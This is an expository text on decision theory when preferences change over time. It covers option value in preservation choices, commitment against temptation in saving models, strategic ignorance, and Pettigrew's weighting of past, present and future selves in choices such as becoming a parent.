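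*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. It fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods, but holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. The saver fits this pattern, since having more savings makes information more valuable to her if her relative risk aversion is 0.5, but less valuable if it is 2.

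Epstein proves that the effect always holds for a choice like the dam, where building is final and waiting keeps every option open. More information can improve the result of waiting, but not the result of building now, because building leaves nothing to decide later. Suppose instead that the planner could flood part of the valley. If flooding less today affected the second period only by leaving more choices open, her problem would resemble the farms and highways. If it also made later people richer, her problem would resemble saving, because they would then have less need of today's restraint.

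### When the later taste is the unknown

The wild maize case involves ordinary uncertainty. Nobody knew what breeders would find, but everybody agreed that cheaper maize would be good. In the valley case, the unknown is how much later generations will care about the valley. If the four conditions hold, the arithmetic is the same, with the later state of people's tastes taking the place of the breeders' discovery.

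Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, wanted to know whether doubt about future tastes is by itself a reason to conserve. In their first model, society has a fixed stock of something like oil and gets utility u(c) from using it at rate c, with each extra unit adding less than the one before. At some unknown date, tastes change once and for all. With probability q, utility is multiplied by 1 + a, and otherwise by 1 − b. The expected multiplier is

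$$g=q(1+a)+(1-q)(1-b)$$

They call the uncertainty symmetric if g is 1, meaning that later people are expected to care as much on average as people do today. They prove that society should then use up the oil exactly as fast as if tastes would never change. When the date of the change is known, society should use less at first if g is above 1 and more if it is below 1.

Suppose two generations share 100 barrels, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and there is no discounting. If the later generation's utility is weighted by an uncertain multiplier with mean g, the first generation should leave 100g/(1 + g) barrels. If the multiplier is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, g is 1 and the first generation should leave 50, as it would if the multiplier were known to be 1. If the multiplier is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, g is 1.25 and the first generation should leave about 56, because doubling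 raises the mean more than halving lowers it.

Uncertainty makes no difference when g is 1 because utility is proportional to the multiplier, so only the average multiplier matters. Learning makes no difference either, because the second generation will use all the remaining oil however much it cares, and in the full model it will use it at the same rate. Knowing the later taste before the second choice would not change what a planner does, so there is no quasi-option value.

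#### Symmetric uncertainty about the valley

In the valley, the taste does affect the later choice. The first version of the example was not quite symmetric, because the valley's expected later value was 9.2 and today's is 8. We can make it symmetric by lowering the probability that later people treasure the valley to 1/3, which gives an average of 20/3 + 4/3 = 8. If the planner will learn the taste, leaving the valley alone is worth

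$$8+\tfrac13\times20+\tfrac23\times10\approx21.3$$

If she will learn the taste, leaving the valley alone is worth more than building now, which is still worth 20. If she won't, leaving it alone is worth 18, so she should build, as she would if tastes were sure to stay the same. Symmetric uncertainty therefore justifies preservation here only because she can learn the taste.

The valley differs from the oil because later people who turn out not to care about it can still dam it and get 10, so they are no worse off than if they had inherited the dam. If they do care, they can keep the valley and get its full value. Waiting is worthwhile only if the possible values are far enough apart. Suppose the valley's later value is equally likely to be some amount above 8 or the same amount below it. If the higher value is 10 or less, nobody will ever prefer the valley to the dam, so learning the value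 is worth nothing. If it is between 10 and 14, learning has some value, but not enough to make up for the 2 that the planner loses by waiting. If it is above 14, she should leave the valley undammed.

Beltratti and colleagues conclude that option value is positive only if we believe that future generations will care more about the environment on average, not just that they may. This is right for the oil but not for the valley. If the chance that later people treasure the valley is only 0.3, its average later value is 7.4, so the planner expects people to care about it slightly less than they do today, but leaving it alone is still worth 21.

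Their second model is closer to the valley. Society now gets utility from the stock itself, as it might from a forest, as well as from using it up. Only the utility of the standing forest changes with tastes. Society clears trees until the next hectare is worth as much standing as cleared. Beltratti and colleagues show that uncertainty about tastes can lead society to keep more forest, the same amount or less, and that it keeps less if the chance that people will come to value standing forest more is small enough. They could not settle what symmetric uncertainty does in this model, but they conjectured that it favours conservation, because a later generation that doesn't care for forests can clear them and enjoy the timber as much as anyone would today.

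If tastes were fixed, the last hectare of forest that today's generation would keep would be worth 1 whether it was cleared or left standing for ever. Suppose instead that the value of standing forest is equally likely to rise or fall by half. If it rises, the hectare is worth 1.5 standing. If it falls, the hectare is worth only 0.5 standing, but people can clear it for close to 1. They may get slightly less than 1, because they will be clearing many hectares and each one adds less, but they will get more than 0.5 or they wouldn't clear it. The average value of keeping the hectare is therefore above 1, so today's generation should keep it and some of the hectares it would otherwise have cleared.

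#### Drift in one direction and drift without end

A planner may also have reason to expect tastes or values to move in a particular direction. Beltratti and colleagues observe that people in industrial countries have come to value clean air and rainforests more over recent decades, but add that later people may live in a more artificial world and be pleased with it. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for posterity*, argue that the greater wealth of future generations may strengthen the case for preserving natural amenities. A planner who knew that the valley would be worth more than 12 in the second period wouldn't need quasi-option value to justify waiting. She would leave the valley alone because 8 + 12 is already as much as the dam would give.

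Tastes may also keep changing after the second period. Suppose a generation finds that it values the valley at only 2. In the two-period example, it builds the dam. Now suppose that many generations will follow, all counting equally, and that there is a 10% chance that the next one will value the valley at 20 and that this taste will then last. If the present generation leaves the valley alone, it loses 10 − 2 = 8. If the taste changes, every later generation gains 20 − 10 = 10, so the expected gain for each is 1. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if more than eight later generations count, even though the people deciding would rather have the dam. The shopper retested bananas for a similar reason.

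### What the valley takes for granted

The planner doesn't need to know the probability of each taste exactly. With the original numbers, if she will learn the taste, she should leave the valley alone whenever the chance that people treasure it is above 0.2. So she would know what to do even if she could say only that the chance was between 0.3 and 0.7.

The planner needs to be more precise about the common scale. The example assumes that the dam is worth 10 to later people whether or not they treasure the valley, which fixes how the utilities of the two possible generations compare. Suppose instead that the generation that treasures the valley gets half as much utility from everything, so that the valley is worth 10 to it and the dam 5. Its preferences are unchanged, but building now is worth 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 18, and leaving the valley alone is also worth 8 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 10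 = 18. If that generation's utilities were any smaller, the planner should build.

The oil model depends even more on the common scale. Multiplying a generation's whole utility function by 1.5 doesn't change how it would use its share of the oil, so nobody could infer the multiplier from that use.

These models also assume that the planner has no influence on tastes. But a dam could change them, since people who grow up beside a reservoir may never miss the valley. If the planner counted their contentment as evidence that the valley had been worth little, she would be relying on a taste her own decision had produced.

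Every calculation here assumes that the later period should be judged by the later generation's taste. Beltratti and colleagues make this assumption when they describe planners who wish to respect the possibility that their successors will care more. It is natural when the later generation consists of different people, who will have to live with the valley or the dam, but it is a moral judgement that doesn't follow from the mathematics. A planner who scored the second period by today's taste would value the valley at 8 whatever later people felt about it, and would build the dam now.

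## Saving for a future self whose wishes one may not share

Suppose the planner in the valley judges the second period by her own taste instead of the later generation's. To her, the valley is worth 8 in the first period but only 5 in the second, when she expects fewer people to live nearby. The dam still yields 10 per period, but now the engineers can't start work until the second period. She can either leave the later decision open or sign a contract that forces the next generation to build.

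If there is a 0.4 chance that later people will treasure the valley and keep it, leaving the decision open is worth 8 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 to her. The contract is worth 8 + 10 = 18. The option to keep the valley is worth −2 to her because only people who disagree with her would use it.

Signing the contract is a *commitment*, which means removing an option now so that nobody can choose it later. Commitment could not help the diner who booked a restaurant before knowing his appetite, because he would choose and judge his dish by the same taste. Someone saving for old age is often closer to the planner's position, because his later self will decide how much of the money to spend, and he may not trust that self to decide well.

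### Three ways to plan for a change of mind

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz asked whether a person who makes the best plan for his spending will follow it if he is free to reconsider and nothing unexpected happens. The answer depends on how he discounts later pleasures. In Strotz's example, someone gives extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that weight stays the same as the date approaches. But if he also cares more about the champagne because the date is closer, his plans can change just because time has passed.

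Let λ(n) be the weight he gives to a pleasure n years away. Strotz proves that he can be sure of keeping to his plan only if each extra year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, so that λ(n) = kⁿ. In 1956, such a person gives a pleasure in 1958 k times the weight of one in 1957. The ratio is the same when 1957 arrives, so he divides his money between the two years in the same way at either date. If his weights instead fall steeply over the first year and more gently afterwards, he will want to spend more in 1957, once it arrives, than he had planned. Strotz supposes that most people are born with weights that fall in this way.

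An invented example shows three ways of dealing with the problem. A man is saving for one trip. This year he can afford a weekend away, which is worth 6 to him. Next year he could afford a week abroad, worth 10, and the year after that a month abroad, worth 16. At any time, he gives an immediate trip its full value and any later trip half its value.

| Planner | What he does | Value of the trip he takes | Score by his present weights |
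|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to wait for the month abroad, but goes for a week next year | 10 | 5 |
| Binds himself | Locks the money away until the third year | 16 | 8 |
| Allows for his later choices | Takes the weekend now | 6 | 6 |

The naive planner waits because half of 16 is more than 6. Next year, the week abroad counts at its full value of 10, which is more than half of 16, so he goes. Strotz calls someone who doesn't foresee this change a spendthrift. The planner who binds himself gets the trip worth 16, which he currently prefers. The third planner can't bind himself, but he knows he would choose the week abroad next year, so he compares the weekend with half of 10 and takes the weekend. Strotz calls this *consistent planning*, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow.

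Consistent planning scores higher than naive planning by the man's present weights, but it gives him the worst trip. A year earlier, when all three trips were still in the future and he halved all their values, he would have scored the naive planner's trip at 5 and the consistent planner's at 3. The value of foresight therefore also depends on which date's weights he uses.

### Paying to remove an option one would resist

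In Strotz's theory, an option does harm only if the later self takes it or if fear of his taking it changes the plan. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, allow for another kind of harm, the effort of resisting. Their agent has a utility function u, which ranks options as she would if she were committing herself in advance, and a function v, which measures how tempting each option is. She values a menu A at

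$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)]-\max_{y\in A}v(y)$$

When the time comes, she chooses the option with the highest sum of u and v. If she passes over something more tempting, she incurs a disutility equal to the difference in temptation. The menu's value is the u of what she chooses minus this disutility.

Suppose that saving a bonus has a u of 10 and no temptation, while spending it has a u of 4.

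| Temptation of spending | Can only save | Can only spend | Can do either | What she does if she can do either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 5 | Saves, at a cost of 5 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | Spends |

When the temptation is 5, she saves the bonus either way, but she would still give up as much as 5 to have it paid straight into a locked account. Strotz's saver would pay nothing to remove an option he knew he wouldn't take. We can therefore test the theories by checking whether people pay to remove temptations they always resist, which only costly self-control explains. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, also contrast what the two theories imply about welfare. Their agent has a single consistent ranking of menus, so an adviser doesn't have to choose between selves who disagree.

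The lecture notes *Dynamic choice* set out the axiom that distinguishes this model from Kreps's. Kreps required a combined menu to be at least as good as either of its parts. Gul and Pesendorfer require *set betweenness*, which puts the combined menu somewhere between the two:

$$A\succsim B\;\Rightarrow\;A\succsim A\cup B\succsim B$$

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that this axiom is too restrictive as a test of temptation. Suppose a saver values saving at 10 and any spending at 4. She knows that either clothes or restaurants will be irresistible, with equal probability and never both, but not which. If her options are saving and buying clothes, or saving and eating out, she gives in half the time and expects 7. If she has all three options, she always gives in and gets 4. The combined menu is worse than either smaller one, which violates the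 axiom even though temptation alone explains her preferences.

### Saving when some of the later wishes are reasonable

Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. This uncertainty also makes people pay to keep their options open, but he left it out of his model. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) includes it by modeling a saver who expects both real changes in what he needs and a constant temptation to spend too much.

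He has an amount y to divide between spending c in the first year and savings k, which he will spend in the second. Before the first year begins, he decides which divisions to allow himself. Then he learns his taste state θ, which is higher when he has more use for money now, and picks one of the permitted divisions. U and W are the utilities of spending in each year. The two selves value a division as follows:

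$$\text{later self: }\theta U(c)+\beta W(k)\qquad\text{earlier self: }E\big[\theta U(c)+W(k)\big]$$

The earlier and later selves agree about θ, so if a child needs braces, both want to spend more in the first year. They disagree about β, which lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of the second year only once the first has arrived. The smaller β is, the stronger the temptation to spend. Only the later self can observe θ, so a rule can't allow extra spending only when it is needed. The earlier self also can't buy insurance that would pay him more when his needs are high. He can only forbid some ways of dividing the money between the two years.

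Suppose he has 100, both utilities are logarithmic, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8. The best rule is that he must save at least 44.4 but can choose freely above that minimum.

| Need, θ | Savings the earlier self wants | Savings the later self would choose if free | Savings under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| 0.75 | 57.1 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
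| 1 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 1.25 | 44.4 | 39.0 | 44.4 |
| 1.5 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 44.4 |

Amador and colleagues prove that if θ has an upper limit, the best rule always includes a minimum level of savings. A tempted self with need θ makes the same choice as an untempted one with need θ/β. When θ is 1, the tempted self spends as if his need were 1.25, which is a possible need. When θ is above 1.2, he spends as if his need were above 1.5, which is higher than any real need. If such selves could choose different amounts, the neediest would spend the most, and even they would spend too much. The earlier self therefore does better to hold them all to one amount.

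It pays to restrict some selves with lower needs too. The minimum should start to bind at the need θ* for which

$$\frac{\theta^*}{\beta}=E[\theta\mid\theta\geq\theta^*]$$

Here θ* is 1 and both sides equal 1.25, so the minimum is the amount the earlier self would want saved for the average need among the selves the minimum restricts. It is too low for some and too high for others. With a need of 1.5, he has to save 4.4 more than even his earlier self would want.

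The next table shows how the scores change as temptation grows. A score of 0 means doing as well as the best fixed amount, which is 50, and 100 means always saving what the earlier self wants.

| β | Minimum savings | Chance that the minimum binds | Score with full freedom | Score with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 42.3 | 27% | 88 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 50% | 44 | 67 |
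| 0.7 | 46.4 | 69% | −42 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 100% | −428 | 0 |

Full freedom is better than a fixed amount as long as β is above about 0.74. A minimum is better than full freedom whenever there is any temptation, although the gain is small when β is 0.9. When β is 0.5, the saver never chooses to save more than the minimum, so he saves 50 however his needs change.

#### When a minimum is enough

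The earlier self may also gain by forbidding some amounts above the minimum. Suppose θ can only be 0.5 or 1.5 and β is 0.6. If the only rule is that the saver must save at least 40, he will save 54.5 when his need is low, although his earlier self wants 66.7. If the rule allows just two amounts, 40 and 66.7, he will choose 66.7 when his need is low and 40 when it is high, exactly as his earlier self wants.

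The gap between 40 and 66.7 does no harm here because his need never falls inside it. When needs can fall inside a gap, it makes some selves save more than they would have chosen and others less. The earlier self counts saving more as a gain and saving less as a loss. Selves with lower needs move up to the top of the gap. Creating a gap therefore helps only if the probability of a need falls steeply enough as needs rise that more selves move up than down.

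Amador and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Let F(θ) be the chance that the need is θ or less, and f(θ) its density, which measures how common needs close to θ are. A simple minimum is the best possible rule if

$$F(\theta)+(1-\beta)\,\theta f(\theta)$$

never falls as θ rises towards θ*. If this quantity does fall somewhere in that range, no simple minimum is best. For a smooth density, the condition amounts to

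$$\frac{\theta f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)}\;\geq\;-\frac{2-\beta}{1-\beta}$$

When β is 0.8, the right side is −6, so the condition holds if needs become at most about 6% less common with each 1% rise in θ. When β is 0.5, the limit is 3%. The example meets the condition because all needs between 0.5 and 1.5 are equally common. The condition is easier to satisfy when temptation is weak, so that is when simple minimum rules are most likely to be best.

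Ambrus and Egorov (2012), in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, point out that the original analysis assumes the best contract lets the saver spend something in each period, whatever his need. If this assumption fails, the best contract may include a penalty for withdrawing money. The penalty wastes money, but it discourages selves with lower needs from claiming to have higher ones. The assumption holds in the example because logarithmic utility makes spending nothing infinitely bad.

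The saver can set the minimum himself by putting 44.4 into an asset that he can't sell before the second year, or a government could impose it through a compulsory pension. The model also applies to citizens who want to limit a government's spending, or parents who want a child to spend more time at school, because it requires only a disagreement of this form. Halac and Yared extend the model to a government whose needs persist, so that this year's need is evidence about next year's.

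Checking savers' needs would help those for whom a minimum is too strict. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, show that if audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. Someone who wants to go well beyond the threshold can ask for an audit, and if it confirms his need, he may do what that need justifies. For example, a pension scheme could let members withdraw money early if they produced a hospital bill.

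### Refusing free information

Good's theorem says that free information never lowers expected utility. It assumes that the person who learns the information will also make the choice, using the same utility function. If a later self with different preferences will make the choice, the earlier self may prefer to stay ignorant. The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti made this argument in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000).

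Suppose a saver could cash in part of his pension next year. This would give him 4 then and cost him either 6 or 12 in retirement, with equal probability, depending on how well the fund does. Today he gives equal weight to next year and retirement, so he wants to leave the money alone in either case. Next year, he will count the retirement cost at half its size. If he knows nothing about the fund, he will expect a cost of 9, count it as 4.5, and leave the money alone.

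Now suppose that somebody offers him a free and perfect forecast of the cost. If the cost is 12, he will still leave the money alone. If it is 6, he will count it as 3 and cash in. By today's standard, he then loses 6 − 4 = 2, so the forecast is worth −1 on average. Without the forecast, his uncertainty would have kept him from cashing in, as a locked account would.

A forecast can still help a saver who will face temptation. If the possible costs were 2 and 16, the average would still be 9, but both selves would want to cash in when the cost was 2. The forecast would then be worth ½ × (4 − 2) = 1. The saver should turn down the forecast only if it is likely enough to reveal a cost between 4 and 8, where his two selves disagree.

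Benkert, Matysková and Starkov (2025), in *Strategic Attribute Learning*, help to show how much disagreement it takes. In their model, a researcher chooses what to investigate and a decision-maker acts on the findings. Each wants the decision to match a weighted sum of several unknown quantities, and the weights may differ. Each loses the square of the distance between the decision and that sum. With one unknown quantity, let r be the researcher's weight on it, w the decision-maker's, and V the amount by which the research reduces its variance. The decision-maker will move the decision by w for each unit that her estimate moves, and the researcher's gain works out as

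$$w\,(2r-w)\,V$$

The researcher therefore gains from learning as long as the decision-maker reacts less than twice as strongly as he would like. If she reacts more strongly than that, he would rather she knew nothing. Benkert and colleagues show that with many unknown quantities, he gives up research entirely if all his weights are low enough compared with hers.

They also apply the model to one person whose preferences may change between learning and deciding, and find that being naive about the change can be an advantage. Under the formula, this could happen if, for example, a saver's weight on some fact will rise from 1 to 3. If he foresees this, he expects learning to be worth 3 × (2 − 3)V = −3V and refuses. If he is naive, he expects a gain of V and goes ahead. His later self, judging by a weight of 3, gains 9V, though by the earlier self's standard naivety was a mistake.

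### When the later taste may be the better one

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs. He says that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. Parfit uses the story to ask whether the older man could release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

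Unlike a saver who can't resist a shopping trip, the nobleman fears a slow and perhaps permanent change in what he thinks right. But the change may be an improvement. The older man might have seen other estates fail after their owners divided them without providing tools or credit. He might also have come to care about people he once dismissed as enemies. If so, the young man's commitment would stop his older self from acting on better judgement.

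The valley shows how much this possibility can matter. By today's taste, the option of keeping the valley is worth −2. By the later generation's taste, leaving the decision open is worth 22 and the contract 18, as in the original example, so the option is worth 4. If the planner thinks there is a probability q that the later taste is an improvement and should therefore be the evaluator, the option is worth

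$$4q-2(1-q)=6q-2$$

If the two tastes share a common scale, she should leave the decision open when q is above one third, even if she doesn't think the later generation is probably right.

Evidence about q is hard to find. The later self's protests don't help because, as Strotz notes, a commitment would have no purpose if one never came to regret it. Its choices don't settle the matter either, because in Amador and colleagues' model, a saver with a need of 1 and a β of 0.8 spends as much as an untempted saver with a need of 1.25.

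Asking the later self about dates that are still far off is more informative. Strotz trusted people to divide their money between two future years as long as neither was close. If a saver wants to spend today but save more from next year on, his wish to spend looks like temptation, but if he wants to spend more in every future year, his taste has probably changed. Similarly, somebody could ask the older nobleman what should happen to his estates after his death, when he would no longer enjoy them.

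Strotz also distinguishes people whose tastes have changed through training from people who have only learned to act consistently. The first group has no use for commitments, while the second will bind themselves when they can and lapse now and then. Willingness to accept new restrictions is therefore a sign of temptation. Refusing them is weaker evidence that temptation is absent, because a naive spendthrift also sees no need for them.

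These tests can show that a change is real and lasting, but a nobleman whom comfort had made selfish might pass them all. Knowing whether he had improved would require knowing what changed his mind. If other young socialists who saw the failed estates also came to oppose giving the land away, the older man has probably learned something that his younger self would have accepted as a reason. If landowners changed their minds just as often without seeing such failures, wealth is a more likely cause. Some cases would remain undecided, because the younger man might reject the standard by which the older one counts as wiser. Strotz thought the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

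The nobleman could still have asked his wife for a better promise. Instead of refusing whatever he said, she would consent only if he gave reasons that would have persuaded him when he was young. She would judge them as an auditor does under an escape clause, and he would lose his estates only if he could give no such reasons for his change of heart.

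## Deciding whether to become a parent when the decision changes what one values

The young nobleman feared that time and wealth would change his ideals. Someone who chooses to have a child may bring about such a change herself. Pettigrew spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt. He saw some of his friends become parents and start to value time with their child above time with their friends, although they liked their friends no less. If adopting changed him in the same way, a parent's life would suit his later values better than his present ones.

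Suppose a woman scores life without children 6 and parenthood 4. If she stays childless, she will still score that life 6, but if she becomes a parent, she will score parenthood 9. By her present taste, she should stay childless, but as a parent she would be more satisfied than she is now. Her choice affects which taste she will have, so the condition of no influence fails, and comparing her satisfaction across tastes assumes a common scale with a common zero. The scores don't determine which taste she should use to evaluate the choice.

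### An experience nobody can preview

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that the woman could arrive at the 9. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about most. Having a first child is often both. People usually make large personal choices by imagining each possible life and asking how much they would value it. The woman cannot imagine being the parent of a child she has never met, so she has no value to put into an expected-utility calculation. Any guess would be based on her current tastes, which parenthood may replace.

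One answer, which Pettigrew calls the fine-graining response, treats her uncertainty about her later utility like any other uncertainty. She might learn from other parents that someone like her has a 60% chance of giving parenthood a utility of 9 and a 40% chance of giving it a 3, for an average utility of 6.6.

Paul replies that such a choice would not be authentic, because the probabilities come from other people's lives and a woman who followed them would be letting strangers' reports replace her own sense of what she wants. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. *Choosing to be changed* discusses this basis for choice under the name "revelation". Rushton reports in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* that Paul accepts that people who choose this way will make mistakes, but thinks they can stay authentic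 even if they give up perfect rationality.

The worry about authenticity is strongest against someone who decides by statistics alone. The woman could instead use them only to predict how she would feel, and decide for herself how much that feeling should count. Wanting revelation also does not determine which experience to choose, since emigrating or going to war would reveal something too.

Parents report on parenthood after it has changed their tastes. Their contentment is evidence about how a woman deciding whether to have a child would feel once she became a parent, but it does not show that parenthood would satisfy the tastes she has now.

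Waiting may not help her much. The planner who left the valley alone learned the later generation's taste in time to act on it, but if this woman can learn what parenthood is like only by having a child, she will find out when she can no longer reverse the choice. She might learn something beforehand by looking after a niece for a month, but that might also make her want a child.

### Looking for one utility function behind the change

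Pettigrew considers three ways to avoid weighing one self's values against another's. The simplest is to deny that the woman's values change. In his example, somebody offers on Monday to bring him ice cream on Friday. He prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays, so he should ask for chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating in the same way all week, and only the flavour that provides it changes. Perhaps the woman likewise always wants to live in ways she approves of at the time. If so, she should judge each year of her life by her tastes that year, and she should have a child, because a short time at 4 followed by many years at 9 is better than 6 throughout.

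Pettigrew accepts this reasoning for ice cream but not for large changes in values. By this reasoning, people should accept any change that would leave them better satisfied afterwards, however alien it is to them now. He asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to give it up for greater satisfaction later. The reasoning also leaves out wishes about the future. He imagines a writer, Chinara, who longs to have finished a novel but will stop caring about it once she has. She never has what she wants while she wants it, yet it does not seem irrational for her to start writing. If the proposal instead used her tastes at each moment to evaluate her whole life, it would become an equally weighted version of Pettigrew's own.

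She could also consult her preferences about her preferences. Someone might prefer to stay childless and still wish she wanted children. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to choosing by such *second-order* utilities. Pettigrew objects that they often change along with the first-order ones. The woman may be content now with not wanting children, and later be just as content with wanting them. Appealing to third-order utilities would only raise the same question.

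Pettigrew also sees no reason why second-order utilities should prevail when they conflict with first-order ones. A person who wishes she liked Handel better than television talent shows could resolve the conflict by learning to like Handel or by dropping the wish. Strohmaier (2021), in his review of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that second-order utilities deserve more than the three pages they get, especially since they return later in the book. Pettigrew's arguments show that second-order utilities cannot settle every case, but they don't rule out counting such wishes for something, for instance as a reason to give more weight to a later self whom the present self would like to become.

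#### One correct utility function

On the most ambitious proposal, there is one correct utility function, and people's values are their best estimates of it. A new parent who says that holding her baby taught her the importance of family would then be reporting a discovery. Her own utility for an outcome would be an average over the functions that might be correct, like the adviser's expected expected utility.

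This would turn a change of values into ordinary learning. Under the *reflection principle*, a person's present probabilities should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If she is certain that tomorrow she will put the chance of rain on Saturday at 70%, she should put it at 70% now. By the same reasoning, if the woman knows that having a child would lead her to estimate the value of parenthood at 9, and regards that change as learning, she should already score it 9 instead of her present 4.

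The principle has exceptions. Pettigrew imagines someone who has eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms and knows he will be convinced in ten minutes that he is floating in space. He has no reason to believe it now, because his later belief will not be better informed. The woman would therefore have to decide whether parenthood improves people's judgement about value or only alters it, much as the nobleman's wife had to judge what had changed her husband's mind.

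Pettigrew rejects the proposal because it needs too many facts about value. Most people agree that the end of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but the proposal also requires a fact about whether a life among books is better than a life in nature, and by exactly how much. If there is no such fact about parenthood and childlessness, the two selves are not estimating the same thing.

### Averaging the selves

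Pettigrew's own answer treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Pettigrew compares the present self to someone who holds office for a time and makes decisions on behalf of everybody in the group. She scores each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that her selves give it. If θ with subscripts s and i is her taste state at time i when the state of the world is s, an act is worth

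$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\sum_{i}\alpha_{s,i}\,u\big(x(a,s),\theta_{s,i}\big)$$

The weights α add up to 1 in each state, so if the woman's present self has weight w, the later self her choice produces has weight 1 − w. Childlessness scores 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6, and parenthood scores 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w, so she should become a parent if w is below 0.6. The last column gives the score for parenthood if, as in the earlier example, she has a 60% chance of coming to score it 9 and a 40% chance of coming to score it 3.

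| Weight of the present self, w | Childlessness | Parenthood, later score known to be 9 | Parenthood, later score 9 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Uncertainty about the later taste lowers the limit on w from 0.6 to about 0.23. The table is also based on the assumption that staying childless does not change the woman's taste. Rushton doubts that declining a new experience ever leaves a person's tastes unchanged. He gives the example of his mother, who never learned to swim as a child and became more afraid of deep water as she grew older. If years without children raised the woman's score for a childless life to 7, she should become a parent only if w were below 0.5.

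#### Why an average of utilities

Pettigrew averages the utilities of a prospective parent's different selves, but not their probabilities. All her selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain of unfairness if she chooses by her present probabilities after taking account of what the others believe. Her selves have no such shared aim for their utilities, so if she followed only her present values, her later self could complain that she had ignored its values.

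Combining the selves' rankings of the options, as the Borda rule does, would lose the strength of their preferences. Averaging their expected utilities would keep it, but can preserve an agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs. In Pettigrew's example, Isaak and Jeremy choose between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. Isaak would much prefer the Thai restaurant if it were serving chicken curry, but he thinks this only 10% likely. Jeremy thinks it 90% likely and slightly prefers the Italian restaurant in that case. Both therefore favour the Italian restaurant, with expected utilities of 2.1 to 1.9 for Isaak and 3.7 to 2.9 for Jeremy. When Pettigrew averages their probabilities and their utilities separately, the Thai restaurant has the higher expected utility, 4 to 2.5. He thinks the underlying beliefs and preferences matter more than a superficial agreement about what to do.

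He also gives a geometrical argument for weighted averages. Suppose one self scores childlessness 6 and parenthood 4, and another scores them 2 and 8. If we plot each pair of scores as a point, a compromise that takes the higher score for each option is at (6, 8), a distance of 4 from each self. The plain average is at (4, 6), only about 2.8 from each. In general, if a compromise is not a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self. The argument doesn't determine which weighted average to choose, because moving along the line between the two selves brings the compromise closer to one and further from the other.

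Pettigrew concedes that the advice can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In his manuscript, he considers adopting a child called Sophie, who may be an introvert or an extrovert. His tastes will shift as he learns which she is. Adopting scores 2 if the description leaves out her temperament and 0 if it includes it, while not adopting scores 1 either way. But this calculation gives the two temperaments equal probability even in cases where his later self has become certain of one. If the probabilities match what the later selves have learned, adopting scores 2 under both descriptions. When later beliefs are formed by ordinary updating, the problem disappears whenever each self's weight is the same in every state. It can return when the weights vary between states, as they do if a later self's weight depends on what that self turns out to be like.

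### How much each self should count

Pettigrew thinks rationality requires little more than that the weights add up to 1, but he gives further reasons for finding some weights more sensible than others. Following Parfit, he gives more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one through shared memories and similar values. This protects people from dropping their values as soon as another set would be easier to satisfy. It also makes large changes harder to justify. If parenthood would change the woman so much that her present self should have a weight of 0.7, parenthood scores only 5.5. To beat childlessness, it would have to be worth more than 10.7 to her later self.

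Past selves can also count if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Suppose the woman spent her twenties saving for a family house because she wanted children, and at that time scored childlessness 3 and parenthood 8. With weights of 0.2 for that past self, 0.5 for the present one and 0.3 for the later one, parenthood scores 6.3 and childlessness 5.4. If she drops the past self and keeps the other two weights in the same proportion, childlessness scores 6 and parenthood 5.9. Whether she owes her past self anything is a moral question, and Pettigrew compares such an obligation to a debt of gratitude to another person.

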